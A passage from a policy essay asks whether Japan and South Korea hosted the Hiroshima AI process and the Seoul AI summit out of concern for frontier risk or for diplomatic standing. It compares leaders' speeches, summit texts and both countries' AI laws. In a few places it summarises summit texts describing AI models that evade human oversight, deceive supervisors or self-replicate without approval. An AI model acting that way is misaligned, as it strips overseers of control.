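The weapons example later became less prominent. Slides from the communications ministry (総務省) list the seven risks in the council's summary of 26 May: leaks of confidential or personal data, easier and more sophisticated crime, disinformation, cyberattacks, the use of AI in schools, copyright infringement, and unemployment. Weapons might fall under crime, but the list does not include loss of human control.

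### What Kishida told foreign audiences

If Japan had talked about danger mainly to impress other governments, we would expect Kishida to have sounded more alarmed abroad than at home. The table compares four of his speeches.

| Date | Audience | On leadership | On benefits | Dangers he named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May 2023 | AI Strategy Council, Tokyo | The G7 chair has to lead on rules | AI could change the economy and society for the better | None in particular |
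| 9 October 2023 | Internet Governance Forum, Kyoto | Japan will lead the creation of international rules | State support for computing, foundation models and small firms that adopt AI | Fake images and disinformation |
| 2 May 2024 | OECD side event, Paris | He launched the Hiroshima process, and the Friends Group will help put its rules into practice | AI can help with health and climate change | Disinformation |
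| 21 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit, by video message | The Hiroshima process is a foundation for wider cooperation | Guidelines help businesses to use AI according to its risks | Disinformation |

Kishida was more specific about the dangers of AI before foreign audiences, but he did not make them sound catastrophic. In Kyoto, he also talked about his plans for industry. *Internet Governance Forum 2023* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2023) records that he described the "infinite possibilities" of generative AI and a coming economic package before the risks, and said he had proposed the Hiroshima process himself.

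Kishida used his strongest language about danger in Paris. In *安全、安心で信頼できるＡＩに向けて* ("Towards Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI"), the Japanese text of his remarks, 岸田 (2024) said that governments must fight AI's "shadow side", and that he had launched the Hiroshima process because international governance was urgently needed to reduce the risks and make the most of the opportunities. His example of the shadow side was disinformation, and one of his remedies was technology that identifies who published a piece of information. In his message to Seoul, *ＡＩソウル・サミット 首脳セッション 岸田総理発言*, 岸田 (2024) referred to "disinformation and other risks". The phrase could include frontier risk, but Japanese officials add such words by habit, so it is weak evidence that he was concerned about it.

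The Bletchley summit, which was about frontier risk, had been the best occasion to say more. Naoko Eto, a specialist on China, reports in 江藤 (2023), in *中国の国際戦略* ("China's International Strategy"), that Kishida drew attention there to the G7 leaders' statement of 30 October and said that the Hiroshima process would produce its full framework by the end of the year. Five days later, Japan's foreign and communications ministries summed up his remarks in the same way in a note to a short briefing, 外務省・総務省's *「広島ＡＩプロセスに関するＧ７首脳声明」の発出* (2023), which lists his appearance as part of the "outreach" for the Hiroshima process. Both accounts are brief, and he may have said other things, but in the briefing his own officials chose to record only that he had publicised Japan's project.

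Other evidence suggests that Kishida took AI seriously in private. According to the report that Asia News Network republished, an aide told the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, another national newspaper, that Kishida thought a "guard rail" was necessary. Kishida also spent part of his summer holiday in August 2023 at a class on generative AI at the University of Tokyo. The class had no foreign audience, though a news photographer was there. Neither the aide's comment nor Kishida's attendance at the class shows which risks he had in mind.

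None of these speeches mentions loss of human control. Masaaki Taira, who led the party team behind the 2023 white paper and became digital minister after Kishida left office, has gone much further. According to Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age*, he named four risks too large for any single country: cyberattacks, biological weapons, AI systems that evolve by themselves, and loss of human control, which he treated as the ultimate danger. This is as plain a statement of frontier risk as any in the summit texts. But Taira was not in Kishida's cabinet, so his statement can't be evidence of what the cabinet believed when it started the process.

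### Takamatsu and Osaka

Japan was proposing rules for AI well before ChatGPT. In April 2016, during Japan's previous G7 presidency, its communications minister, Takaichi, suggested to her G7 counterparts in Takamatsu that they work on guidelines for AI research and development. *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* ("International Rule-Making on AI and the Impact of Generative AI"; 上河辺, 2023) describes what followed. The ministry set up an expert conference that October and published draft guidelines "for international discussion" in July 2017. In March 2019, the government adopted its own principles for a human-centred AI society and proposed them to the G20, which Japan chaired that year. The G20's trade and digital ministers then agreed on a set of AI principles in Tsukuba, according to a timeline in *AI戦略をめぐる国際的な議論* ("International Debates on AI Strategy"; 江間, 2023).

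Data Free Flow with Trust, the scheme that Kishida promoted over lunch in Hiroshima, came from the same G20 presidency. Shinzo Abe, then prime minister, made it a theme of the Osaka summit in June 2019 and launched international talks on digital trade there. Four years later, Japan persuaded the G7 to set up a standing arrangement to put the idea into practice.

Japan therefore used the chair to propose AI rules in 2016, 2019 and 2023. Fear of frontier models can't explain the first two occasions, because the models of that time could barely write a coherent page. This is good evidence for the matching-priorities premise, at least in diplomacy. It is weaker evidence about motive, because the chair offers international attention to a country that wants standing and control of the agenda to one that wants to change the rules. Officials' work between presidencies is better evidence of motive.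 The communications ministry's conference kept meeting until 2022 and produced a second set of guidelines, on the use of AI, in August 2019. Few people outside Japan can have noticed this work, which suggests that the ministry cared about the content of the rules.

Japanese officials' statements shifted around 2023, mostly towards disinformation and copyright. Long practice doesn't rule out a new fear of frontier risk that year, but officials who had become afraid of it should have started talking about it more.

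### Bridge-weaving

In the fullest scholarly account of Japan's role, an article in the *Journal of Digital Media & Policy*, Ayako Takemi of the University of Tokyo calls the strategy "bridge-weaving diplomacy" and divides it into two stages. In 2023, Japan worked with the other G7 members to bridge their different approaches to regulation. The European Union was preparing a binding law, while the United States relied more on voluntary commitments, and the Hiroshima texts gave them a common basis without requiring either to give up its own system. Japan then tried to weave this agreement into a wider one through the Friends Group and cooperation with Southeast Asian countries.

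Takemi draws on official sources, events from 2023 to 2025 and interviews with people who had inside knowledge. Such interviews are a good way to learn how negotiators reached a compromise, but they are less reliable about why a government wanted one, since participants have an interest in presenting their work as a public service. Official sources have the same bias. Takemi has also advised the Japanese government, as she mentions in the summary of a 2026 talk in *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue*.

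Takemi's account suggests that Japan wanted workable common rules more than standing. In her view, Japan was trying to reduce fragmentation, because countries were adopting rules that did not fit together and might conflict. She also thinks Japan wanted to give more legitimacy to a model based on human rights, the rule of law and wide consultation, while other powers were promoting one based on state sovereignty. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, who suggest next steps for the process, also treat it as a route to a common framework. David Boling, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, was less impressed. In GZERO Media's *Japan confronts the "dark side" of AI*, he said that Japan wanted to influence how other countries regulate, but would "nudge countries, not judge countries", and he doubted that much beyond high-level principles would result. He and Takemi disagree about the value of the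 result, but both describe a country seeking influence over rules, and neither account depends on a fear of frontier AI.

The Friends Group was as much a diplomatic project as a regulatory one. Kishida launched it in the year Japan marked sixty years in the OECD, on the day he gave the keynote speech to the organisation's ministerial council. *岸田首相、AIルールで国際枠組み OECD演説、東南アジア連携訴え* (2024), by the news agency Jiji (時事通信), reports that the speech was the first by a Japanese prime minister since 2014 and that he said Japan would be a "bridge" for Asia. He urged the OECD to accompany emerging countries as they develop and not to impose its values on them. Much of the speech was about economic security and new OECD members, and AI was one part of a larger effort to bring developing countries closer to the West.

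Japan has kept the group going. It had 55 members, up from 49 at the launch, according to lecture slides from NMDA (2025), a Japanese technology foundation. In March 2026, 190 people from 35 countries and regions came to Tokyo for the group's second in-person meeting, where they spent three hours in small working groups, according to Takemi's summary. The organisers also announced an action plan for the year. By then, Japan had given up the G7 chair more than two years earlier and was on its third prime minister since the launch. Its continued work suggests that the government wanted more than credit for 2023, although Japan still gains standing from leading the group. A better test would be whether it puts as much effort into projects led by others.

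### Could a frightened government have acted this way?

A defender of Japan's sincerity could accept all of this and reply that a country worried about frontier risk, but with modest AI capacity of its own, ought to mediate between other governments. Japan had no developer near the frontier in 2023. The Cabinet Office's issues paper shows Japanese models with 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020. A strict Japanese law would therefore have controlled few dangerous models. A much weaker code that American companies followed might have reduced the risk more, and Japan could get such a code only by finding wording that both Washington and Brussels would accept.

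The reply explains why Japan preferred voluntary rules and worked so hard for consensus, so the mildness of the Hiroshima texts doesn't prove indifference. It explains less well why officials chose the topics they did. A government convinced that frontier risk was serious could have compromised on how binding the rules were and still used its position as chair to put weapons and loss of control among the first topics. The risk of a coordinated cyberattack or a novice with a pathogen would have been no harder to explain to voters than copyright. Japan's leaders mostly talked about fakes, although they knew of at least the weapons risk because it was in their own briefing paper.

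Taira's speech contains a better version of the reply. He argued that if Western countries tighten their rules while others remain unconstrained, the result will be imbalance rather than safety, so international governance of AI must include China. A government that feared frontier AI might well reason this way and try to bring the two sides together. But China was not among the Friends Group's founding members, and most of the countries that joined from outside the G7 have no frontier developer. Their support gives the Hiroshima code more legitimacy but brings few additional frontier models under it.

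## What South Korean officials said they wanted from the Seoul summit

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 because it was Japan's turn, regardless of its government's views on AI. South Korea could have signed the Bletchley Declaration and let another country host the next summit, so its decision to host should be better evidence of its motives than Japan's presidency is of Japan's.

How South Korea came to host is less clear. On 1 November 2023, the first day at Bletchley, the UK government announced that South Korea "has agreed to co-host" a small virtual summit, but didn't say who had proposed this. "Agreed" suggests that someone had asked, as Obama did before the 2012 nuclear summit. South Korea could have refused, and in that sense it volunteered. But the role was small, because Britain would share the work of running a teleconference to check progress since Bletchley and prepare for the French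 summit. A government might accept such a role just for a little recognition, so the decision doesn't show how worried Seoul was about frontier risk.

The summit was also part of a growing friendship with Britain. Later that month, Yoon and Sunak signed a partnership agreement, which the UK government published as *The Downing Street Accord* (2023). It covers arms exports, semiconductors, offshore wind and a new round of trade talks, and mentions the AI summit in half a sentence. The two leaders also promised to strengthen their partnership "through the G7", although South Korea is not a member.

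### Lee's report on Bletchley

At a briefing for reporters in Seoul on 7 November, the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said South Korea would do its utmost to "become the center of international discussions on AI norms", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Leads Global AI Norm Discussions... Hosts AI Safety Summit*. He also promised to look closely at two ideas from Bletchley: a safety institute and a framework for testing AI safety.

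The science ministry's (MSIT's) own English account of the briefing appears in the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023). It includes what seems to be the same sentence, except that Lee wants South Korea to lead the discussions "along with the United Kingdom". The difference matters a little, because leading leaves more room for influence over the rules than being at the centre, which suggests standing. The ministry's wording is also more modest, since Britain shares the lead, but its headings call South Korea a "powerhouse in AI" that is "becoming a global leader" in the debate on norms.

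The ministry counted three achievements at Bletchley. Its delegates had learned about other governments' policies, they had held a series of bilateral meetings, and Lee's opening and closing statements had shown the world South Korea's status in very large AI models. In the bilateral meetings, the South Koreans said they wanted minimal regulation to avoid holding back industry, and they asked for votes for Busan's bid to host the 2030 World Expo. The officials who wrote this list of achievements wanted the trip to look worthwhile, and they thought status would impress readers more than any progress on risk.

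Lee had been just as frank at Bletchley. *Korea calls for AI reliability at global summit* (The Korea Times, 2023) reported that he called there for adequate safety and reliability "within the scope that does not hinder the development of AI technology". No other statement by a South Korean official supports the weak-conviction premise so directly, because conviction about frontier risk means accepting some limits on AI development for the sake of safety, and Lee ruled out measures that would hinder it. Many ministers would agree with him that rules shouldn't smother a useful technology.

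### The global pivotal state

Yoon was already calling for new digital rules two months before ChatGPT's release. He set out what his office calls the New York initiative in September 2022, and followed it with a Paris initiative in June 2023 and a speech to the UN General Assembly that September, according to Ji (2024), in *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use*. The same month, his government announced a Digital Bill of Rights, a charter with five principles (freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity) that Yoon and Lee both presented at Bletchley. Fear of frontier models can't have started the campaign, though it could have given Yoon a new reason to continue.

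He and Lee also proposed an international AI organisation under the United Nations. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon warns that disinformation can threaten freedom at AI Safety Summit* (2023) reports that South Korea planned its AI Global Forum to support the launch of such a body. This looks like a bid for influence over the rules, since a government that wanted only praise would hardly need to propose a new institution. But neither Yoon nor his foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, repeated the proposal in his opening remarks in Seoul six months later. They may have dropped it because a host has to look for consensus, or because it had never mattered much to them.

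The campaign was part of a wider foreign policy. Under the slogan "global pivotal state", Yoon wanted South Korea to take on responsibilities well beyond the Korean peninsula, and hosting international meetings was one way to do that. In 2024, the country hosted two other large meetings that dealt with AI.

In March, South Korea hosted the third Summit for Democracy, part of a series the United States had started. Emerging technology was the main theme, and Cho (2024) said in *Opening Remarks* that the aim was to counter AI-powered disinformation and digital surveillance. A Canadian briefing, *Nascent Summit for Democracy turns attention to AI*, interprets South Korea's role as host as a sign of its ambition to become a global pivotal state.

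In September, South Korea hosted a summit on military AI, known as REAIM, which the Netherlands had first held in The Hague the year before. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) that more than 90 states sent representatives to Seoul and 61 supported the final document. One session considered how AI might affect the spread of weapons of mass destruction, a topic that overlaps with frontier risk and matters a good deal to a country bordering North Korea. South Korean companies exhibited military AI in the hotel lobby and promoted it to foreign visitors.

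The foreign ministry wrote that South Korea, "as a global pivotal state", would build on the leadership in AI that it had established through the military summit, the AI Seoul Summit and the AI Global Forum. According to Ji, the ministry thought the September meeting had raised the country's status. The Dutch government's *Towards responsible AI in military domain* (2024) also calls South Korea a "Global Pivotal State" that has led the global debate about AI by hosting events. The Dutch were co-hosts and had good reason to be polite, but their description still gave South Korea some of the recognition from others that a country needs to gain standing.

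So officials treated the meetings as a series that raised South Korea's rank, which is good evidence for the motive premise but poor evidence that they didn't care what the meetings were about. A government worried about the separate dangers of disinformation, frontier models and autonomous weapons might also have hosted all three summits. Orta (2025), in *How South Korea advanced its trade and technology agenda*, sees a consistent message in the three, that governments should balance the risks of AI against its rewards. Only the May summit had frontier AI as a main subject, so we can infer very little from the number of meetings about how concerned officials were about frontier risk.

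### Leadership, industry and danger

The presidential office made its plainest claims about status on 20 May 2024, the day before the summit. Wang Yun-jong, a deputy national security adviser, told reporters that hosting showed that Yoon's digital initiatives and the skill of South Korean companies "have been recognized globally". Park Sang-ook, the president's senior secretary for science, expected the leadership gained at the summit to increase the country's influence and help it become one of the world's top three AI powers, an "AI G3 country". Both remarks appear in *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week*, on the South Korean news portal Daum.

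The table sorts these and other statements by what the speakers claimed.

| Speaker and audience | Leadership | Industry | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Bletchley ministers, 1 November 2023 | South Korea will contribute to a global order for safe AI | Safety measures must not hinder development | Risks in general |
| Yoon, Bletchley leaders, 2 November 2023 | The Digital Bill of Rights offers principles for the AI era | Generative AI has raised productivity | The digital gap, disinformation in elections |
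| Lee, reporters in Seoul, 7 November 2023 | South Korea will be at the centre of the debate on norms | Low-power AI chips | AI's use of electricity and its carbon emissions |
| Presidential aides, reporters in Seoul, 20 May 2024 | Hosting proves that the world recognises Yoon's initiatives | The summit will help South Korea into the top three | Deepfakes and false news |
| Yoon, leaders at the Seoul summit, 21 May 2024 | The summit will bring existing work on AI norms together | Free and open research will bring growth | The digital divide, deepfakes |
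| Cho, AI Global Forum, 22 May 2024 | South Korea can help to shape the rules | The country is a leading producer of AI software and hardware | Disinformation, surveillance, rules that conflict |

Park wanted standing partly because it would help South Korea's AI industry, so it is hard to say which he wanted more. The ambition continued after the summit. In September 2024, Yoon launched a presidential AI committee meant to take the country into the top three, according to the South Korean presidential office's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024).

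Officials claimed a high rank for their country more boldly when they spoke to the South Korean press. *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (Yoon, 2024), in an unofficial translation from the Korean, does not mention the top three. Yoon called his country a "responsible member of the international community", praised Britain and the United States for leading on safety institutes, and offered a South Korean institute as one "node" in their network. The contrast suggests that the presidential office wanted domestic prestige from the summit, though a president addressing other leaders would naturally be more tactful than an aide addressing reporters.

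None of the statements in the table mentions weapons or loss of human control. Son (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit to discuss ways to make AI equitable*, reports that one anonymous presidential official came close to frontier risk by linking AI safety to national security, but the official was referring to deepfakes. Kishida used the same example that week. Yoon's first concern was a wider digital divide between people with and without good technology, which is an argument for spreading AI faster.

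Some officials did show an interest in risks beyond disinformation. In *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*, Nam (2024) reports that a senior presidential official predicted "noticeable progress" from Bletchley in defining AI's risks and working out how to assess them. Such a technical aim would impress few voters, so it is better evidence of concern than a warm speech. The prediction was also accurate, since the ministers went on to agree to develop thresholds for severe risks. Explaining the plan for a safety institute, Lee said "we cannot ignore our anxiety over associated risks to our society", according to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). He included himself among the anxious, but "risks to our society" is broad and need not mean frontier risk.

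On the day of the briefing, Yoon also put forward a firmer message in a joint article with Sunak, published in the South Korean newspaper *JoongAng Ilbo* and Britain's *i*. They argued that only global standards could stop a "race to the bottom", and said they would ask companies to do more to show how they assess and respond to risk. Because the article was joint, it isn't possible to tell how much of the warning was Yoon's own.

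### Who widened the agenda

Seoul added innovation and inclusivity to the goal of safety. Inclusivity meant that poorer people and countries should share the benefits of AI.

The earliest sign of the change is in the science ministry's account of Bletchley. According to the ministry, many delegations asked to meet the South Koreans after the announcement and hoped the new host would look for additional agenda items. Lee responded by talking about low-power AI chips, a topic that later appeared in the ministers' statement. The account may be true, but the ministry had an interest in showing that other countries wanted South Korea's ideas.

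By April 2024, the two hosts were presenting the summit differently. In the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, looked forward to advancing "the global conversation on AI safety", while Lee hoped for cooperation on "not only AI safety but also AI innovation and inclusion". In May, South Korean officials presented the broader agenda as their own. Song Sang-hoon, a senior official at the science ministry, told reporters that "we will present" the three goals to the world, "expanding beyond AI safety alone", according to The Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*. Yoon opened the summit by saying it was a pleasure to expand its scope.

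The three goals also look like Yoon's own work. Safety and innovation are both principles in his Digital Bill of Rights, and inclusivity is close to its principles of fairness and solidarity. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada also credits South Korea with broadening the discussion. South Korea was very probably the host that pushed for this change, though the evidence doesn't show who first suggested it, and other countries may have asked for it earlier.

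Britain doesn't seem to have resisted. The April announcement has a paragraph on Britain's own enthusiasm for innovation, and the governments at Bletchley had already agreed to consider rules friendly to it. On one day, the two hosts even seemed to reverse their usual emphases. Wang told reporters that the leaders' session would "focus more" on AI's risks and side effects, while the UK government described the same session as being about innovation and inclusivity as well as the Bletchley promises.

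The presidential office valued the wider agenda for raising the summit's standing. After the leaders met, it said that expanding the agenda beyond safety had made the series the only leaders' forum on AI governance as a whole, The Asia Business Daily reported. Yoon added that the Seoul Declaration had raised an agreement between ministers to one between leaders. CSIS, by contrast, had some sympathy with critics who thought the wider agenda had diluted the series.

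### Britain and the companies' promises

The summit's best-known result, the safety promises from sixteen companies, probably owed more to Britain than to South Korea. Britain had published guidance on safety practices for frontier developers in the week before the Bletchley summit, and companies were due to explain at the Seoul leaders' session how they were keeping the promises they had made at Bletchley. Britain appointed Imran Shafi, its director of AI policy, and Henry de Zoete, the prime minister's adviser on AI, to work on the preparations. The British government also announced the sixteen companies' promises. Daum's *Global tech giants pledge safety commitments at AI summit in Seoul* credits both hosts with securing them, but cites a British statement.

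South Korea's contribution was smaller but not trivial. Yoon had publicly joined Sunak in asking companies to do more, and two of the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments were South Korean. His government also had its own company pledge, the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which Google, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, SK Telecom and other firms adopted at the AI Global Forum, according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024). Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* (2024) calls the two documents similar, but the Seoul pledge lacks the Commitments' best-known clause, under which a company would hold back a model it could not make safe enough.

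The ministers' closing statements reflected this division of work. Donelan talked about "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models". Lee said the summit had established three goals for AI governance, and promised more cooperation among safety institutes and more sharing of successful low-power chips. From these two statements alone, frontier risk would look like a British concern that South Korea had agreed to accommodate.

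But Donelan also said that Britain would "continue to play the leading role on the global stage". No government had done more than Britain's to put frontier risk on the diplomatic agenda, and it boasted about its leadership as freely as South Korea did. Boasting therefore isn't evidence that a government lacks sincere concern about the risk.

### Did the wider agenda help safety?

South Korea could argue that a summit on safety alone would have lost the interest of other governments. Most have no frontier developer to supervise, and many are more concerned about whether they will have access to AI at all. According to Son, a presidential official told reporters that narrowing the gap with the "Global South" was on the agenda. If including this goal persuaded poorer countries to stay and sign a text about severe risks, it also served safety.

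Attendance gives this argument only modest support. Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, which is more specific about severe risks than the Bletchley Declaration. But all six had also endorsed the Bletchley text, when innovation and inclusivity were not headline themes. The number of signatories fell from 28 countries to 27. In April, a Reuters article in BusinessWorld reported that far fewer leaders and ministers were expected than at Bletchley, and that the Canadian and Dutch governments did not plan to attend. Both ended up signing. Brazil did not, but it had mentioned a clash with a G20 event, which a different agenda would not have resolved. A narrower summit might have lost more countries, but there is no way to tell from these figures.

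The extra topics did not push safety off the agenda, which is better support. Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told Computer Weekly after the summit that the series was still the only international forum where AI safety dominated the agenda. She also valued it as one of the few places where the United States and China discussed the subject together. Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, a British campaign group, liked the wider agenda because it made room for harms that people already suffer. CSIS had doubts about dilution but considered the agreement to link the safety institutes a real achievement.

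South Korean officials didn't themselves argue that a wider agenda would help safety by keeping the process alive. They said it was balanced, reflected the president's vision and gave the summit a unique rank. The closest they came was the science ministry's remark that other countries wanted more topics. They may have had the safety argument in mind without stating it, and the wider agenda may well have helped keep the process alive, but its effect on safety looks like a by-product. South Korea also wasn't solely to blame for what came next. France had its own plans for the following summit, and French officials were already telling CSIS that safety would be one of five topics.

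## How much frontier risk appears in the texts and laws the hosts backed

In their speeches, Japanese and South Korean leaders returned repeatedly to fakes, but some of the documents they endorsed cover much more alarming risks. Under the Hiroshima code of conduct, developers should check whether their models could help someone acquire a nuclear weapon, and the ministers' statement from Seoul covers models that might deceive the people supervising them. If the governments believed what they signed, they were more concerned about frontier risk than their speeches suggest. But signing a voluntary text requires little conviction, so the laws each country passed at home are a better test of the premise that their concern was weak.

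### The Hiroshima principles and code

The guiding principles are short. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) describes them as general principles without detailed guidance, and they also lack detail on frontier risk. They rule out building systems in ways that facilitate terrorism, but they don't name any type of weapon or dangerous capability.

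The first action in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, on testing, lists seven kinds of risk that developers should attend to "as appropriate". The first covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including the possibility that a model might make it easier for people outside any government to develop or use such weapons. The second is the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Three others cover models that control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, and events that set off a chain reaction affecting a whole city. The remaining two cover bias, privacy and disinformation.

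The phrase "loss of control" does not appear in the code. Self-replication comes closest, since a model that copies itself without permission would be hard to shut down, but the code mentions it in only one line, without explanation. The G7 governments asked companies to test for dangers involving weapons and self-replication, which is sensible even if one thinks these dangers unlikely. *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk*, an article in the Australian computing magazine Information Age, therefore reads too much into these clauses when it takes them as a tacit endorsement of the view that AI might threaten human existence.

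Much of the G7's list also comes from the United States. The voluntary commitments that seven American companies made to the White House in July 2023 name biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, tool use, self-replication and societal risks, in the same order and nearly the same words as the G7 text. Both texts even include the remark that cyber capabilities can be useful for defence. The G7 added nuclear weapons, the training of other models and the risk of a chain reaction.

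The match shows where the wording came from, but not which delegation brought it into the talks. The United States is the obvious guess, though Japan, as chair, could also have proposed the list because Washington had already accepted the language. The frontier items are less likely to have begun as a Japanese concern, because the seven risks that Japan's AI Strategy Council had listed in May 2023 did not include self-replication or mention weapons by name. Japan might have objected to the items if it had thought them absurd, but its acceptance is weak evidence of concern. Habuka and Socol de la Osa find that the code aligns closely with policies the G7 members already had, so accepting it required little of any of them.

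The code calls for companies to act voluntarily while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed" approaches of their own, which created an expectation that governments would do more later. The G7 has since added a voluntary reporting framework, and Japan's 2025 law was an opportunity to go further.

### The Seoul texts

The three main documents from Seoul differ greatly in how directly they address frontier risk. The table compares them with the Hiroshima texts.

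| Text | Weapons | Cyber capability | Self-replication | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima guiding principles | Only a general reference to terrorism | Not named as a model's capability | Not named | Not named |
| Hiroshima code of conduct | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Finding and exploiting weaknesses | Named | Not named |
| Seoul Declaration | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
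| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Chemical and biological | Not among its examples of severe risk | Named, when no human has approved it | Named as evading human oversight |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Left to each company | Left to each company | Left to each company | Left to each company |

In the declaration, the leaders recognised that organisations developing frontier AI have a particular responsibility, and otherwise referred to a broad range of risks. The ministers were much more direct the next day. Their first example of a severe risk is a model that gives real help to someone outside government who wants chemical or biological weapons. Their second is a model able or inclined to evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people or replicating on its own. No other text that either host endorsed at these meetings describes loss of control so plainly. The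 ministers also wanted more evidence about highly capable agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

The companies' commitments name no particular danger. Each company decides which severe risks to measure and where to set its thresholds, with input from its home government where appropriate. If a company sets a high threshold, its models may never reach it, which weakens the promise not to develop or deploy an unsafe model.

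It is unclear who proposed the passages on weapons and oversight, because neither the declaration nor the ministers' statement attributes clauses to particular governments. Britain is the most likely source, since it had written about both dangers before Bletchley. South Korea, as co-host, could probably have weakened the passages if it had disliked them. But the declaration, which bears Yoon's name, is vaguer than the statement his ministers accepted the next day.

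Japan signed the ministers' statement too, without the prestige of hosting. That counts slightly in its favour, but 26 other countries signed as well.

### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and the Utilization of AI-Related Technologies, commonly called the AI Promotion Act, on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. Article 1 describes AI as a foundation for Japan's economic and social development and gives the law's aims as better lives and a sound economy. The basic principles in Article 3 include keeping the ability to do AI research in Japan, making industry more competitive and taking a leading role in international cooperation. The last of these principles puts into law an ambition that officials had expressed about the Hiroshima process.

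The Act places most of its duties on the state. The government must draw up an AI Basic Plan, and the prime minister heads a new AI Strategy Headquarters. Businesses that use AI or offer AI products should try to use it to become more efficient and create new industries, and they must cooperate with the government's measures (Article 7). The Act has no penalties for companies that refuse. It doesn't require developers to test models or report accidents, and it sets no computing threshold.

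Two articles could still matter for safety. Article 13 requires the government to prepare guidelines in keeping with international norms, which could bring the Hiroshima code into domestic policy. Article 16 requires it to study cases in which improper use of AI has violated people's rights, and allows it to give companies guidance and advice based on what it finds. Because this second power mainly applies after harm has occurred, it could help a ministry learn from a fraud but would be poorly suited to dealing with a pathogen.

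The Act covers risk only briefly. Article 3 states that improper development or use could encourage crime, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement and other harm to people's peace and rights. All three examples were on the AI Strategy Council's list two years earlier. The Act includes none of the additions from the Hiroshima code, although Japan chaired the talks that produced the code. "Other harm" could include an attack with a biological weapon, but the phrase is broad enough to include almost anything.

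Habuka and Socol de la Osa mention a February 2024 concept note in which Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed a stricter law than the one the government later chose. This basic law for "responsible AI" was aimed at advanced foundation models with significant effects on society. The state would have designated the developers of such models, required them to test for dangers and report to it, and punished breaches. The proposal came from the party and never became a government bill, so the government did not abandon a promise when it chose a lighter law. But the note shows that politicians in Tokyo had considered a law on frontier models and knew how one might work.

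Masaaki Taira, who has called loss of human control the ultimate danger, was digital minister in the cabinet that sent the penalty-free bill to parliament in February 2025. Either he thought a Japanese statute would do little about that danger, or his view did not prevail. In both cases, we can infer from the Act what the cabinet was prepared to require, but not what every member feared.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

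South Korea's National Assembly passed the country's AI law on 26 December 2024, according to *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, a guide from FPF, an American privacy think tank. The opposition held a majority in the Assembly, which had impeached Yoon twelve days earlier. The law is therefore not simply the work of the government that hosted the summit, although the same science ministry wrote the detailed rules and now applies them. The law came into force on 22 January 2026.

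The purpose clause of South Korea's AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, combines human rights and dignity with national competitiveness (CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). However, the Act has more articles on industry than on trust. In the Ministry of Science and ICT's official list of articles (2026), the chapter on developing technology and industry has seventeen, on matters such as training data, start-ups, data centres and help with selling abroad. The chapter on ethics and trust has ten, and some of those are mild, covering ethics principles and voluntary ethics committees.

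Much of the regulation concerns "high-impact AI", a category based on how people use a system rather than how capable it is. It includes systems for energy supply, medical devices, loans, hiring and student assessment. An old, simple program that rejects loan applicants could qualify, so the rules for this category have little to do with frontier risk.

Article 32 is different. A company with a model in its scope must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the science minister. ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026) ("Frontier AI Comes Within the Regulatory Framework") gives the three conditions, all of which a system must meet:

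1. Its training used at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in total.
2. It uses the most advanced AI technology.
3. It could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The first figure, which the South Korean government borrowed from American practice, is 10^26 additions and multiplications in training. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Training computation is a rough proxy for danger, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it, and a small model trained on a large one's outputs may gain some of its skills. At Seoul, the ministers had discussed thresholds based on what a model can do. Computation is easier to check, but a threshold based on it can miss a dangerous model.

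The government believed that no model, in South Korea or abroad, qualified when the law took effect, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). On computing power alone, this is doubtful. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took several times 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The government could still be right in law, because a model above the computing threshold is exempt if it fails either of the other two conditions, and both leave room for judgement. But in that case, whether the duty applies to anyone depends on the government's judgement, and the computing threshold matters much less than it appears to. After another year of larger models, the government's position must be harder to defend.

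The penalties are light even for a company the law covers. Jie reports that officials would first order the company to correct the problem and could fine it only if it ignored the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,300, which is trivial for a company that can afford to train such a model. The government also said it would not investigate or punish anyone for at least a year, and that it might extend this grace period.

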